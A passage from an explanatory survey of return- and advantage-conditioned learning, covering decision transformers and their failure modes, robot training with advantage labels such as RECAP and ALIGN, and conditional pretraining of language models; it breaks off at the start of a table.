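Users cannot type in such a summary, so the program samples many values of z, predicts the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return. Yang and colleagues prove that this prediction equals the average return the policy will achieve if the data match the environment and training is perfect.

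Dichotomy of Control tests its method on a game with two levers, adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. In one version, the good lever wins 90% of the time and the bad lever 10%, but the recorded players pulled the good lever only 10% of the time. Each lever therefore accounts for half the wins in the data, so a model conditioned on winning pulls each lever half the time and wins 50% of its games. That is well above the recorded players' 18% but far below the possible 90%, which the paper's method nearly reached. Conditioning on a different outcome would not have helped, because the only other outcome is a loss.

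Yang and colleagues also used FrozenLake, a game in which the player moves across ice and may slip sideways. They made 30%, 50% or 70% of the recorded moves random. The decision transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control at 30%, but at 70% it was barely better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies.

### How much chance can the method tolerate?

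Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a request works well under three conditions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a share α of the recordings reach the requested return.
- Near-determinism: after any action, there is a chance of at most ε that the reward or next state differs from its usual value.
- Consistency: the program lowers the request by each reward as it arrives, as the decision transformer does.

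If an episode has H steps and each step can earn between 0 and 1 point, the policy's average return falls short of the request by at most:

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

When ε is zero, the shortfall is also zero. Requesting the best possible return then produces an optimal policy, as long as some recordings from every starting state reached that return.

With a little randomness, the guarantee depends heavily on how common the requested return is. In a ten-step game where one action in a thousand has an unusual result, the policy falls short by at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the recordings reach the requested return. If only a hundredth do, the limit is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score.

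The two-option gamble has the same problem. It is nearly deterministic, departing from its usual result only 1% of the time. But a return of 10 is even rarer, occurring in 0.5% of the recordings, and always by chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a similar gamble to show that no proof could improve their limit by more than a constant factor.

Writing text is deterministic in this sense, because choosing a token adds exactly that token to the sequence. Russo shows that, under this condition, a model trained on successful texts runs in the same mix of situations it was trained on, so a small training loss leads directly to a small loss in performance. The process is no longer deterministic if success depends on something outside the text, such as how a reader replies.

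The coverage condition can also be hard to meet in deterministic settings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a game in which, roughly, a player enters one of two rooms and presses a button for points until they first choose not to. Each press earns 1 point in the good room and half a point in the bad room. The recorded players pressed the button only 10% of the time in the good room, compared with 50% in the bad room.

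A score of 3 takes three presses in the good room, which happens in roughly one visit in 1,000, or six presses in the bad room, which happens in about one visit in 128. A model asked for a score of 3 therefore goes to the bad room. It would go to the good room only if asked for a score too high to reach in the bad one, and in a game of 20 steps, at most one recording in ten billion has such a score. Each extra step makes these recordings rarer.

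A value-based method needs far less data here because it learns from single steps. The data only needs to include steps where pressing the button in the good room gives 1 point and allows another press. Value-based methods also don't need a near-deterministic environment or a well-chosen request. But their networks are often unstable in training, and their guarantees need assumptions that are harder to interpret.

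Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation where a point moves across a plane towards a goal. The training data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. Return-conditioned models did well when the reward rose gradually near the goal, but they never earned a positive return when a ring of penalties surrounded it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent so long in the ring that their total return was negative.

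### Joining parts of different recordings

The pieces of a good route may also be spread across different trajectories, as in the map with two walks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can fail to join the pieces even with infinite data.

In their example, one group of players starts at P. Half of them move to Q, where they all make the wrong move and score 0. Another group starts elsewhere, passes through Q, makes the right move and scores 1. The best plan from P is to go to Q and make the right move. But nobody who started at P scored 1, so the data do not define what a policy conditioned on a score of 1 should do at P. A policy conditioned on 0 moves from P to Q half the time and then makes the wrong move.

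Changing the request to 1 on arrival at Q would help a model that reads only the current state, but not a decision transformer, which also reads the history, because everyone who came to Q from P made the wrong move. The history helps a decision transformer infer which policy it is continuing, but also leads it to repeat that policy's mistakes.

The team tested this with a moving point and a wall. Some recordings went upwards from the start without reaching the goal, and others went from the left side to the goal. A small network that read only the current state joined the two kinds of recording into a full route and did almost as well as value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. When the team added recordings that went right from the start, the small network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the usual route in the recordings until it reached a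 place where the return label was informative, so the requested return had not caused it to join the two kinds of recording.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the rule that found the short route on the map, which requests the highest recorded return at every step instead of counting down. In a deterministic task, this rule never does worse than counting down from a return in the data. It can still miss a route if the good second half appears only in other recordings, so Liu and colleagues also propose looking several steps ahead. They prove that with enough steps, the method finds the best policy that the data support.

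The rule is less suitable for games of chance. In the two-option gamble, the highest recorded return is 10, so the program would request a return that it can get only by luck.

The practical gains have been mixed. On the nine D4RL robot datasets, a small return-conditioned network averaged 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets and 66.9 with the rule. For the decision transformer, the average rose only from 74.7 to 76.5. Adding a learned value function to the method brought the average to about 85. In the medium-sized ant mazes, where success depends on joining routes, the small network scored less than 1 out of 100 with or without the rule.

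Other variants also bring back the value estimates that the decision transformer was designed to avoid. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) trains a network, called a critic, to predict the average return of each action and how much it varies. The policy still learns to copy the recorded actions, but it is also penalised when the critic's prediction for its chosen action does not match the requested return. This makes the policy less likely to choose an action just because it was once lucky, since an action that wins 10 points once in a hundred tries has a low average. On the two-lever game, the method came close to the best possible result.

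It also raised the D4RL average from 77.7 to 82.4, although about 70% of the total gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium. An earlier variant, the Q-learning decision transformer, replaces the recorded returns with learned value estimates. In the scores that Wang and colleagues collected, it did worse than the original decision transformer on all six datasets with results for both. The Elastic Decision Transformer instead shortens the history during play, so that the model can leave a poor recording and continue from a better one.

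### When imitating successes makes a policy worse

Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with the behaviour policy that produced the data. If that behaviour policy is a mixture of specialists, the new policy can beat the mixture and still be worse than the specialists. This is how Eysenbach and colleagues show that imitating relabelled successes can make a policy worse.

An agent receives requests for fruit, half for apples and half for pears, and can use either of two vending machines. The left machine gives an apple 60% of the time and a pear otherwise, and the right one does the reverse. The agent already uses the left machine for apple requests and the right one for pear requests, so it succeeds 60% of the time, which is the best possible.

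The developer now records the agent, labels each recording with the fruit that came out, and trains a new policy on all of them. In 60% of the recordings that ended with an apple, the agent used the left machine. In the other 40%, it was trying to get a pear and used the right machine. The new policy copies these proportions when someone requests an apple, so its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. This is better than the 50% from choosing a machine at random, but worse than the original agent's 60%.

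Eysenbach and colleagues describe conditioning on an outcome as two steps. The first averages the policies for all the requests into one behaviour policy, and the second shifts that average towards actions that reach the requested outcome. The second step always helps, but the first can lower the return by more than the second raises it. In their example with two tasks and a single state, the return falls by about 13%. They also prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse every time.

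The averaging does no harm if different requests lead the agent through different states, because there is then nothing to mix. It can help if the requests require similar actions, since each request gains more examples. It does the most damage when requests require different actions in the same states, which is more likely when the tasks or starting points vary widely or the environment is highly random.

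Their correction trains a second policy on the same recordings without labels, to estimate the average behaviour. Dividing the labelled policy by this average leaves a measure of how much each action helps with the request. The method then multiplies that measure by the agent's old policy for the same request:

new policy = old policy for this request × (labelled policy / unlabelled policy)

The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. For an apple, the left machine has a ratio of 0.6/0.5 and the right one 0.4/0.5. The old policy never used the right machine for apples, so the new one doesn't either, and the success rate stays at 60%. If the agent had started by choosing at random, repeated rounds of the corrected method would move it towards the left machine, while the uncorrected method would leave it at 60% left and 40% right.

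The formal guarantee also needs a limit on which recordings can be reused across tasks, but Eysenbach and colleagues found this limit unnecessary in practice. They compared the corrected and uncorrected methods on five goal-reaching tasks. The correction's median improvement was only 3% on the original tasks, but 149% when they skewed the distribution of actions and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the original benchmark may have been easy by accident, because its data were close to evenly spread.

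The correction requires a record of what the agent was trying to do in each episode, which recordings collected from many people often lack. If only one outcome matters, a developer who can collect new data can more simply ask the agent for only that outcome during collection. The mixture then contains only one policy, so the averaging step disappears.

### What more data or a larger model can cure

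The losses from luck and averaging appear even in the exact formulas, which assume unlimited data and a perfect model, so a better fit brings the model closer to the wrong policy. Paster and colleagues tested this for luck by training on different amounts of data from the game 2048. Increasing the data from 5% of the recordings to all 5 million steps did not change the decision transformer's win rate, while ESPER's results moved closer to its targets. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly conclude that larger datasets and more powerful networks cannot solve the averaging problem. In the two-lever example, the model would still pull the bad lever half the time after training on a billion recordings from the same players.

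To address these failures, the developer has to change the labels (for example, to advantage labels), the mixture of behaviour in the data, or the training method.

More data can help a decision transformer join routes if it comes from players who behave differently. Another million recordings from the two groups at Q would not help, but a few players who went from P to Q and then made the right move would give it an example to copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the difficulty as arising when the joined path never appeared in the data. A larger network might generalise to such a path, but the wall experiments suggest that developers should not rely on this.

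More data and a larger network help most when the requested return is in the recordings but rare. A larger network can represent more of the policies that go with different returns. More recordings make the estimated policy more accurate, though possibly slowly. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the error from finite data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes 16 times as many. For the two rooms with buttons, even this rate is optimistic, because the developer would first need billions of recordings to find one good example.

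## Can a model deliver outcomes beyond those in its data?

Requesting an outcome absent from the training data can work only if the model's behaviour changes with the request. In Chen and colleagues' original plots, achieved returns rose with requested returns. Later tests found much weaker agreement between the two, often for returns well within the range of the training data.

### Models that barely use the request

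Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained a decision transformer on varied recordings of a simulated four-legged robot and then gave it a range of reward targets. If the model follows its target, the robot should collect about that much reward in total. In these runs, the robot collected reward at a nearly constant rate whatever the target, continued at the same pace after reaching it, and finished far above it.

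The team then examined the transformer's attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from the others and add up to one for each token. The token that the model uses to predict the next action gave most of its weight to states and very little to the returns-to-go. This fits the robot's behaviour, though a token with a small weight can still affect the prediction.

A likely explanation is that the label often adds little to the prediction. The last few states and actions already show how well a recorded player is doing, and the training loss only rewards predicting that player's next move. When the model runs, it predicts its next move from its own recent ones in the same way, so it keeps playing at the same level.

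Results also depend on how well the data covers the requested return. *Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a decision transformer on recordings of Hopper, the one-legged robot. The model matched its targets only where the dataset contained plenty of similar returns. It missed them in the lower range, where data was sparse, and above the best recorded return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* found that HalfCheetah hardly changed its behaviour when the requested return changed.

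### Making the request count

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) changes the network so that it must use the label. It removes the returns-to-go from the main sequence and feeds them back in two ways. First, in one attention step, each state or action attends only to the return tokens. Second, the network rescales and shifts the representation of each state or action by amounts calculated from the return-to-go at the same time step.

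Tanaka and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced target returns for each dataset, from near the bottom of its recorded returns to near the top, and scaled the results so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest 100. Over 12 robot datasets, the decision transformer missed the target by 19.5 points on average and RADT by 10.8. On four Atari games, RADT's average miss was about two thirds smaller than the decision transformer's. Much of that difference came from Qbert, where the decision transformer's error was very large and varied widely between training runs. Without Qbert, RADT's average miss was about half the decision transformer's.

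The rescaling seems to reduce error more than the attention step does. On varied Hopper recordings, RADT's error was 36% of the decision transformer's. It rose to 59% without the attention step and to 93% without the rescaling. On the medium HalfCheetah recordings, however, the complete method barely helped, missing by an average of 36.3 points, compared with 36.9 for the decision transformer.

Pei and colleagues' method, Doctor, checks each action before the agent takes it. Suppose the agent still has to earn 50 points of the requested return. Doctor draws many returns close to 50, and the transformer predicts an action for each. A value function trained on the same recordings estimates the return each action would lead to. The agent takes the action whose estimate is closest to 50.

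On the medium datasets, this check reduced the average miss from 26.2 to 16.2 for HalfCheetah, from 12.9 to 10.4 for Hopper and from 28.6 to 12.0 for Walker. It adds little computing time because the network can evaluate all the candidates at once.

The team also deleted the best trajectories from the Hopper and Walker recordings, then requested returns higher than any left in the data. Doctor's achieved returns still followed the requests for some distance past the highest remaining return, and followed them much better than the decision transformer's did. This is possible because a value function can join parts of different trajectories, so the best achievable return may be higher than any in the data.

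Requests for low returns can also be hard to meet. In a maze where the agent earns more the closer it is to the goal, Doctor achieved a return of 80.2 when asked for 80, but 37.8 when asked for 10.

Someone might want a moderate outcome in a simulated clinic, where the return measures how well a treatment works but stronger treatment brings more adverse events. When asked for 40% of the best return in the data, Doctor improved on the cloned clinicians' return by 22% and had 52% fewer adverse events. When asked for 80%, it improved on their return by 65% and had 40% fewer. The decision transformer's treatment changed very little between the two requests.

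Q-ALIGN DT, the method in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, uses a value function during training instead. It raises or lowers a request by a random amount and compares the estimated values of the model's actions before and after the change. If the request and the estimated value moved in opposite directions, the training loss adds a penalty. The penalty only trains the model to choose better actions for higher requests, so the usual imitation loss has to match each request to the right level of play.

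The value function also needs examples of good play, or it will only reflect the average player in the recordings. Q-ALIGN DT therefore trains it on what the current model would do next if given a higher target return.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* compares the methods on nine D4RL robot datasets, using a scale where an expert scores 100. The decision transformer missed its targets by 21.4 points (root mean square), RADT by 18.6 and Q-ALIGN DT by 9.0. RADT's advantage over the decision transformer is much smaller here than in RADT's own paper, and on one HalfCheetah dataset RADT did much worse. The two papers chose their targets differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

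Part of Q-ALIGN DT's gain comes from a small extra layer that processes the inputs before the attention step. Without that layer, the typical miss rises from about 9 points to about 13.

A method can score highly without matching the return requested. Two other methods in the comparison push the policy directly towards actions with high estimated values. They scored well on D4RL when asked for high returns, but missed their targets by 33 and 34 points because they performed near their best whatever return was requested.

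A model that follows requests can sometimes perform tasks it never trained on. A Q-ALIGN DT model trained on ordinary HalfCheetah recordings was asked to run at particular speeds, with the target return as the only control. It averaged −142 on this task, where 0 is a perfect score, compared with −765 for the decision transformer and −122 for MACAW, which was trained on the speed task itself.

### Letting the model propose its own target

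All these methods still need someone to choose a sensible target return. That is difficult when one model plays many games, since a good score in one may be impossible in another. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single model on recordings from 41 Atari games and used it to generate the target return.

Their model predicts a return before it predicts an action. Without any adjustment, it would propose returns as often as they occurred in similar recorded situations, and so play like the average recorded player. The program therefore multiplies the probability of each return R by a factor that grows with R:

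P(R | expert) ∝ P(R) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

R_low and R_high are the ends of the range of returns. κ controls how strongly the program favours high returns, and Lee and colleagues set it to 10. The program draws a return from the adjusted probabilities, and the model predicts an action to match that return.

Suppose the model gives a return of 0 a probability of 60%, a return of 50 just under 40%, and a return of 100 only 0.01%. After the adjustment toward high returns, the program requests 50 about 95% of the time and 100 about 4% of the time. It usually requests a high return, but seldom one that is almost impossible according to the model. The model draws a new return at every step, so the target can rise when the game goes well, unlike in a countdown from a fixed target. Chen and colleagues used a similar weighting to find short paths on a graph.

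Lee and colleagues also compared the model's three best runs in each game with the best recorded run, and found that the model did better in several games. This comparison favours lucky runs, but it is some evidence that the model can play better than the runs in its data.

This method does not prevent requests for returns that can be reached only by luck. In the earlier game, which offers a choice between a guaranteed point and a 1% chance of 10 points, a return of 10 occurs in 0.5% of the recordings. The method would still request that return 98% of the time, because its weighting gives the highest return a factor of about 22,000.

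### Retraining on the model's own attempts

A more direct way to get outcomes beyond the data is to collect new data. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) first train a model on fixed recordings, then use it to collect new trajectories. The memory for this second stage starts with the best recorded trajectories. In each round, the model acts with a target return of about twice an expert's. The program adds the new trajectory to the memory, removes the oldest one, and trains the model further on the updated memory.

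Before storing a trajectory, the program relabels it with the returns the agent actually achieved, much as *Hindsight Experience Replay* did with goals. The model must also act somewhat randomly, because an agent that always takes the same actions won't discover anything new.

How much practice helps depends on the task. Starting from the medium Hopper recordings, it raised the score from about 67 to about 98, but the HalfCheetah score stayed at about 42.

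In the river game, repeatedly training the model on its own wins moved its success rate towards the best possible. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024). They also identify two errors that a model makes when it imitates other players and can correct by learning from its own play.

### Auto-suggestive delusion

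The first error arises when the recorded players knew something that the recordings leave out. Douglas and colleagues describe a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. The recordings contain the trades and profits, but not what the trader knew.

A model trained on these recordings buys half the time and sells half the time. It learns, correctly, that a profit follows whenever the trader buys. But when the model buys, its choice is random and provides no evidence about the price. It still predicts a profit with certainty, but makes one only half the time. This is an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. Ortega and colleagues analysed these delusions in 2021.

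Asking for a profit would not help, because every recorded trade made one. A language model can make the same mistake when it guesses a research paper's author. Once the name is in the text, the model may treat it as something the text's writer knew, and build on it.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock of 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the last five changed. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last switches. A small transformer trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses too.

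The team measured the delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance. After training on the model's own attempts, with failures labelled as such, this fell from 1.39 to 0.18, as the model no longer predicted that its guesses would be right. The rate of correct solutions rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model still had no information about the last five settings.

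The expert recordings were still useful. A model trained only on random play solved about 0.05% of the locks, because it first had to discover the ten fixed settings.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

The second error is about the model's own later moves. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds every time guarantees a win, but a player who starts with diamonds and later chooses hearts loses. A player who starts with hearts wins half the time, whatever they choose next.

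The best plan is to choose diamonds three times. But if the recorded players chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with diamonds won, compared with half of those who started with hearts. Two thirds of the recorded wins therefore start with hearts, so a model asked for a win starts with hearts two thirds of the time.

If the model does start with diamonds, it plays perfectly, because every recorded win from that position continued with diamonds. But it undervalues diamonds on the first move because it chooses as if it would play the later rounds as badly as the recorded players did. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It makes a model too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row. The formula for the conditioned policy contains the same assumption, since an action's chance of success depends on how the recorded players continued after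 it.

The random players win 37.5% of their games, and the model wins two thirds. If the model trains on its own wins, it becomes more likely to start with diamonds, because it won every game it started that way.

| Policy | Starts with diamonds | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Trained on the players' wins | 33% | 67% |
| After one round on its own wins | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
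| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any task with finitely many states and actions, a fixed length and a single win-or-lose result at the end. The proof requires that the starting policy give every action nonzero probability in every state, and that each round reproduce the winning games exactly. They measure incoherence as the divergence between the model's behaviour with and without a request to win, and it shrinks to zero in the limit.

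The theorem is about a single outcome, so it doesn't conflict with Eysenbach and colleagues' proof that repeated training on a mix of attempts at different goals can make a policy worse. Each round of training also takes the model further from the recorded behaviour, which matters if the developer was relying on that behaviour being safe.

The team tested the second error with noughts and crosses. They first trained a small decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games. In each of two further rounds, the model was asked to win, played 10,000 games against a random opponent, and was trained on the results. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round and 0.83 after the second. When moving second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first round and didn't change after the second.

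However, the measured incoherence did not clearly fall. For games in which the model moved first, it was 4.48 before practice, 4.05 after one round and 4.63 after two. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. But the experiment gives stronger evidence that practice improves play than that it does so by reducing incoherence.

A larger model or more recordings of the same players would not fix either error. In both cases, the model predicts the recorded players correctly but errs because it is not one of them.

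### Advantage labels for robots

The largest practical use of these ideas is in robotics. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that lets such a model improve through practice. RECAP labels actions by their advantage instead of their return.

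RECAP starts with a reward based on a person's label of each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step subtracts one point, and a failed attempt subtracts many more at the end. A second, smaller network, the value function, is trained to predict the remaining return from the camera images and the instruction. When a task is going well, that return is minus the number of steps left until success.

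The program then compares the value function's prediction at one moment with its prediction 50 steps later. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts another 600 steps. If the prediction is 520 after the next 50 steps, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, and the advantage is +30. If the prediction is 570, the advantage is −20.

RECAP turns this number into a binary label, "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The label comes just before the action in the training data, so it affects only the movements the model learns. When the robot is running, the program always supplies the positive label.

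The developer sets the threshold separately for each task. In the initial training, on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, about 30% of the data counted as positive. In later practice, the share was usually about 40%. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, the team labelled only about 10% as positive, so that the label would mark unusually fast work. With a stricter threshold, the positive label represents a larger improvement, but fewer examples have it.

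The program also leaves the label out 30% of the time, which teaches the model how it would act without a request. The difference between the two can then strengthen the request:

new policy ∝ unlabelled policy × (positive-label policy / unlabelled policy)^β

When β is 1, this is the policy for the positive label. The ratio is the same as in Eysenbach and colleagues' correction, and a higher β amplifies it. Amin and colleagues found that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive. They mostly rely on the threshold, and use a β of 1.5 to 2.5 where it helps.

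Practice then takes place in rounds:

1. The model trains on demonstrations of the task, all with the positive label.
2. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts, a person watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
3. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far, and the program calculates new labels.
4. The model trains on the same data with the new labels, and the robot starts another round.

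Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the expert's action was good. They can show the robot how to recover from a situation it would rarely escape on its own. In each round, both networks start from the general model rather than the previous round's version, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing gradual drift.

The next table compares the final models with the same models before practice, when they had trained only on demonstrations of the task. The hourly rate is the number of successful attempts per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability.

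| Task | Practice data | Successes per hour | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up by 50% | Over 90% success after one round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success still below 90% |
| Double espresso | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, over 90% success |
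| Cardboard boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Doubled | About 90% success in folding and in labelling |

The hourly rate for boxes fell after the first round and rose only after the second. Most of the remaining box failures happened because the robot ran out of time. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position from which it often got the collar wrong. Two rounds of practice brought its success rate to 97%.

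On the T-shirt and shorts task, Amin and colleagues also used the same data to compare labelling with advantage-weighted imitation and a version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Both alternatives folded far fewer items per hour than RECAP. Weighted imitation was reasonably reliable but slow. The team thinks weighting wastes data because it almost ignores the poorer actions, while a labelled model learns from all of them.

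### Why an advantage label reduces the luck problem

If a robot places a cup well but spills the coffee two minutes later, a return label marks the good placement as part of a failure. An advantage label instead compares the situation just before the action with the one shortly after it. The value function supplies an average for the rest of the episode, so later luck does not affect the label.

The comparison also removes the effect of luck in the starting position. A shirt that lands almost flat is quick to fold, so the attempt will have a high return even if the robot works clumsily. The value function predicts a quick finish from that position, so the advantage is positive only if the robot finishes faster than predicted.

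Luck within the 50 steps still counts. During initial training, RECAP uses the whole episode's actual result instead of the later prediction. This takes less computation but leaves in all the luck after the action.

The binary label reduces the loss from conditioning on lucky outcomes. In the two-option gamble, the recorded players averaged 0.55 points, so taking the certain point has an advantage of +0.45, losing the gamble −0.55 and winning it +9.45. With the threshold at zero, all 1,000 certain plays and the ten winning gambles get the positive label. A model asked for a positive advantage takes the certain point 99% of the time and averages 0.99 points, compared with 0.1 when asked for a return of 10.

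A threshold above 0.45 would bring the problem back, because only the ten lucky gambles would pass. The developer therefore has to be careful about demanding results far better than usual.

Advantage labels also don't fix predictor-policy incoherence. In the card game, the random players won 37.5% of the time overall and 25% of the time after starting with diamonds, so even a perfect value function for these players would give diamonds a negative advantage. A model conditioned on a positive advantage would always start with hearts and win half its games, which is better than the random players but worse than the two thirds it would win if conditioned on winning. Further rounds of training would not correct the error if the model never tried diamonds again.

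Human corrections can help here, since an expert can show the robot an entire good plan. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP otherwise explores very little, relying on random variation in the robot's movements. RECAP also needs people to judge each attempt and reset the scene.

### Where advantage labels fall short

An advantage label is useful only if it is correct and the model acts on it. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found problems with both, using recordings of robots stacking bowls and hanging keys. Half of the recordings contained failed attempts followed by retries.

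To check the labels, they marked the mistakes in a separate set of recordings by hand. For bowl stacking, 98% of the moments that RECAP's method labelled "positive" were labelled correctly, but the method missed 29% of the moments that should have been positive. Errors in the value function are one cause. Subtracting one uncertain prediction from another makes the errors larger relative to the difference, and near the threshold even a small error can flip the label.

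ALIGN trains a network to compare two images from a recording and classify directly, without the subtraction, whether the second shows clear progress over the first. The network learns from normal demonstrations, which need no human labels because later images generally show more progress. This reduced the share of missed positives from 29% to 21% for bowls and from 14% to 11% for keys.

The other problem is that a text label has only a weak effect by the time it passes through the large language and vision network and reaches the movement generator. This resembles the neglected return token in the decision transformer. ALIGN uses the label to rescale and shift the numbers in every layer of the movement generator, much as RADT does with the return-to-go.

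The team ran 30 trials of each version on each task.

| Training method | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning normal demonstrations | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Cloning all recordings, including retries | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style labels, given as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's labels, given as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels, given to every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

With 30 trials, one success changes the score by more than three percentage points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The RECAP-style version is also a reimplementation without rounds of practice, so its results do not show how well Physical Intelligence's full system would have done. A finer label with three levels did not help. Even when every layer received it, the model succeeded in 86.7% of trials on bowls and only 33.3% on keys.

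*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared RECAP's labelling with its own on a fixed amount of recovery data. Its method gives a value of 1 to successful demonstrations and to the part of a recording where the robot recovers from a mistake. The actions that led to the mistake get 0. In an attempt that fails completely, the value starts at an estimate of how far the robot got and falls quickly towards zero, so that the model can still learn from a good beginning.

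Labels of this kind made a large difference when the data were mixed. On towel folding, training on the largest dataset gave a success rate of 20% without labels and 70% with them.

The comparison with RECAP covered towel folding and pouring water, with ten trials of each task in each condition. In the disturbed trials, a person interfered once, for example by moving an object or making it slip. Both methods started from the same model and had 100 recovery episodes. Under normal conditions, RECAP's labelling averaged 75% success and RePO-VLA 70%. With disturbances, RECAP averaged 60% and RePO-VLA 65%. Each gap is one trial in 20, and Liufu and colleagues conclude that neither method dominates.

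The two datasets were the same size but were collected differently. RECAP's came from the robot's own attempts, which seldom went badly wrong. For RePO-VLA, the team deliberately caused slips and collisions and recorded people correcting them. Doubling the recovery data from 50 episodes to 100 raised RECAP's average from 55% to 75% under normal conditions and from 30% to 60% with disturbances. These gains were much larger than the difference in results between the two kinds of label.

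## How are language models trained to produce text of a requested kind?

Conditional training puts a label in front of text, much as RECAP puts one such as "Advantage: positive" in front of a robot's movements. The developer scores each stretch of text, prefixes it with a control token that marks the score as high or low, and trains the model on next-token prediction as usual. At run time, the program supplies the high-score token to request good text.

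CTRL (2019) was trained on text labelled by its source, which is only a rough guide to whether anyone would want a model to write that way. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead labelled text by quality during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. They compared this method with several alternatives, and describe it as mirroring the decision transformer, with a control token in place of the return.

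### Good and bad sentences

Korbak and colleagues tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted text: offensive comments, personal details such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. They scored the training text with a classifier that estimated the probability that each sentence was offensive, a detector that counted personal details, and a style checker that counted violations in each line of code. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens.

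Each sentence or line of code then got a "good" or "bad" token, depending on a threshold. For personal details and code style the threshold was zero, so one violation made a sentence or line bad. For offensive text, a sentence was good only if the classifier gave it no more than about a 0.06% chance of being offensive. Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents, which was CTRL's approach. The team also left 1% of sentences unlabelled so that the model would see some ordinary text.

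The formula for the conditioned policy applies here too, with sentences as the actions and "good" as the outcome. The score depends only on the text, so the chance that a given sentence is labelled "good" is either 1 or 0, and luck plays no part as it did in the two-option gamble. A perfectly trained model asked for "good" text would never write a sentence that the scorer marks as bad, and it would write all other sentences in the same relative proportions as before. It would also reproduce the scorer's mistakes, because the labels come only from the scorer.

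At run time, the program starts the text with the "good" token. When the aim is to avoid offensive text or personal details, it then sets the probability of both the "good" and "bad" tokens to zero, so the model cannot label its next sentence "bad" and continue in that style. For code, it blocks only the "bad" token and deletes the "good" tokens afterwards.

### Comparison with filtering and weighting

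Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other uses of the same scores:

- Filtering drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the others to make up the number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good sentences as usual, but lowers the probability of each token in a bad one.
- Reward weighting multiplies each sentence's loss by exp(R/β), where R is its score.
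- Advantage weighting does the same with the score minus the model's own prediction of it.

The team sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them. The average probability of offensive text was 1.41% for the ordinary model and 0.11% for the conditionally trained one, about 13 times lower. The conditionally trained model's figure was still falling when training ended.

To measure how much each method reduced general ability, Korbak and colleagues calculated each model's divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was the only method for which, in all three tasks, no alternative both reduced unwanted text more and diverged less from GPT-3. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted text, and did better than conditional training on code style. But for personal details and code, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Unlikelihood training worked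 well for offensive text and poorly for the other two tasks.

The weighting methods reduced unwanted text only slightly, perhaps partly because of the settings used. In the offensive-text task, scores ran from −1 to 0 and β was 1 for reward weighting, so even a sentence the classifier rated as certainly offensive kept 37% of a clean sentence's weight.

Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table shows the average scores.

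| Pretraining method | Offensive-text models | Personal-details models |
|---|---|---|
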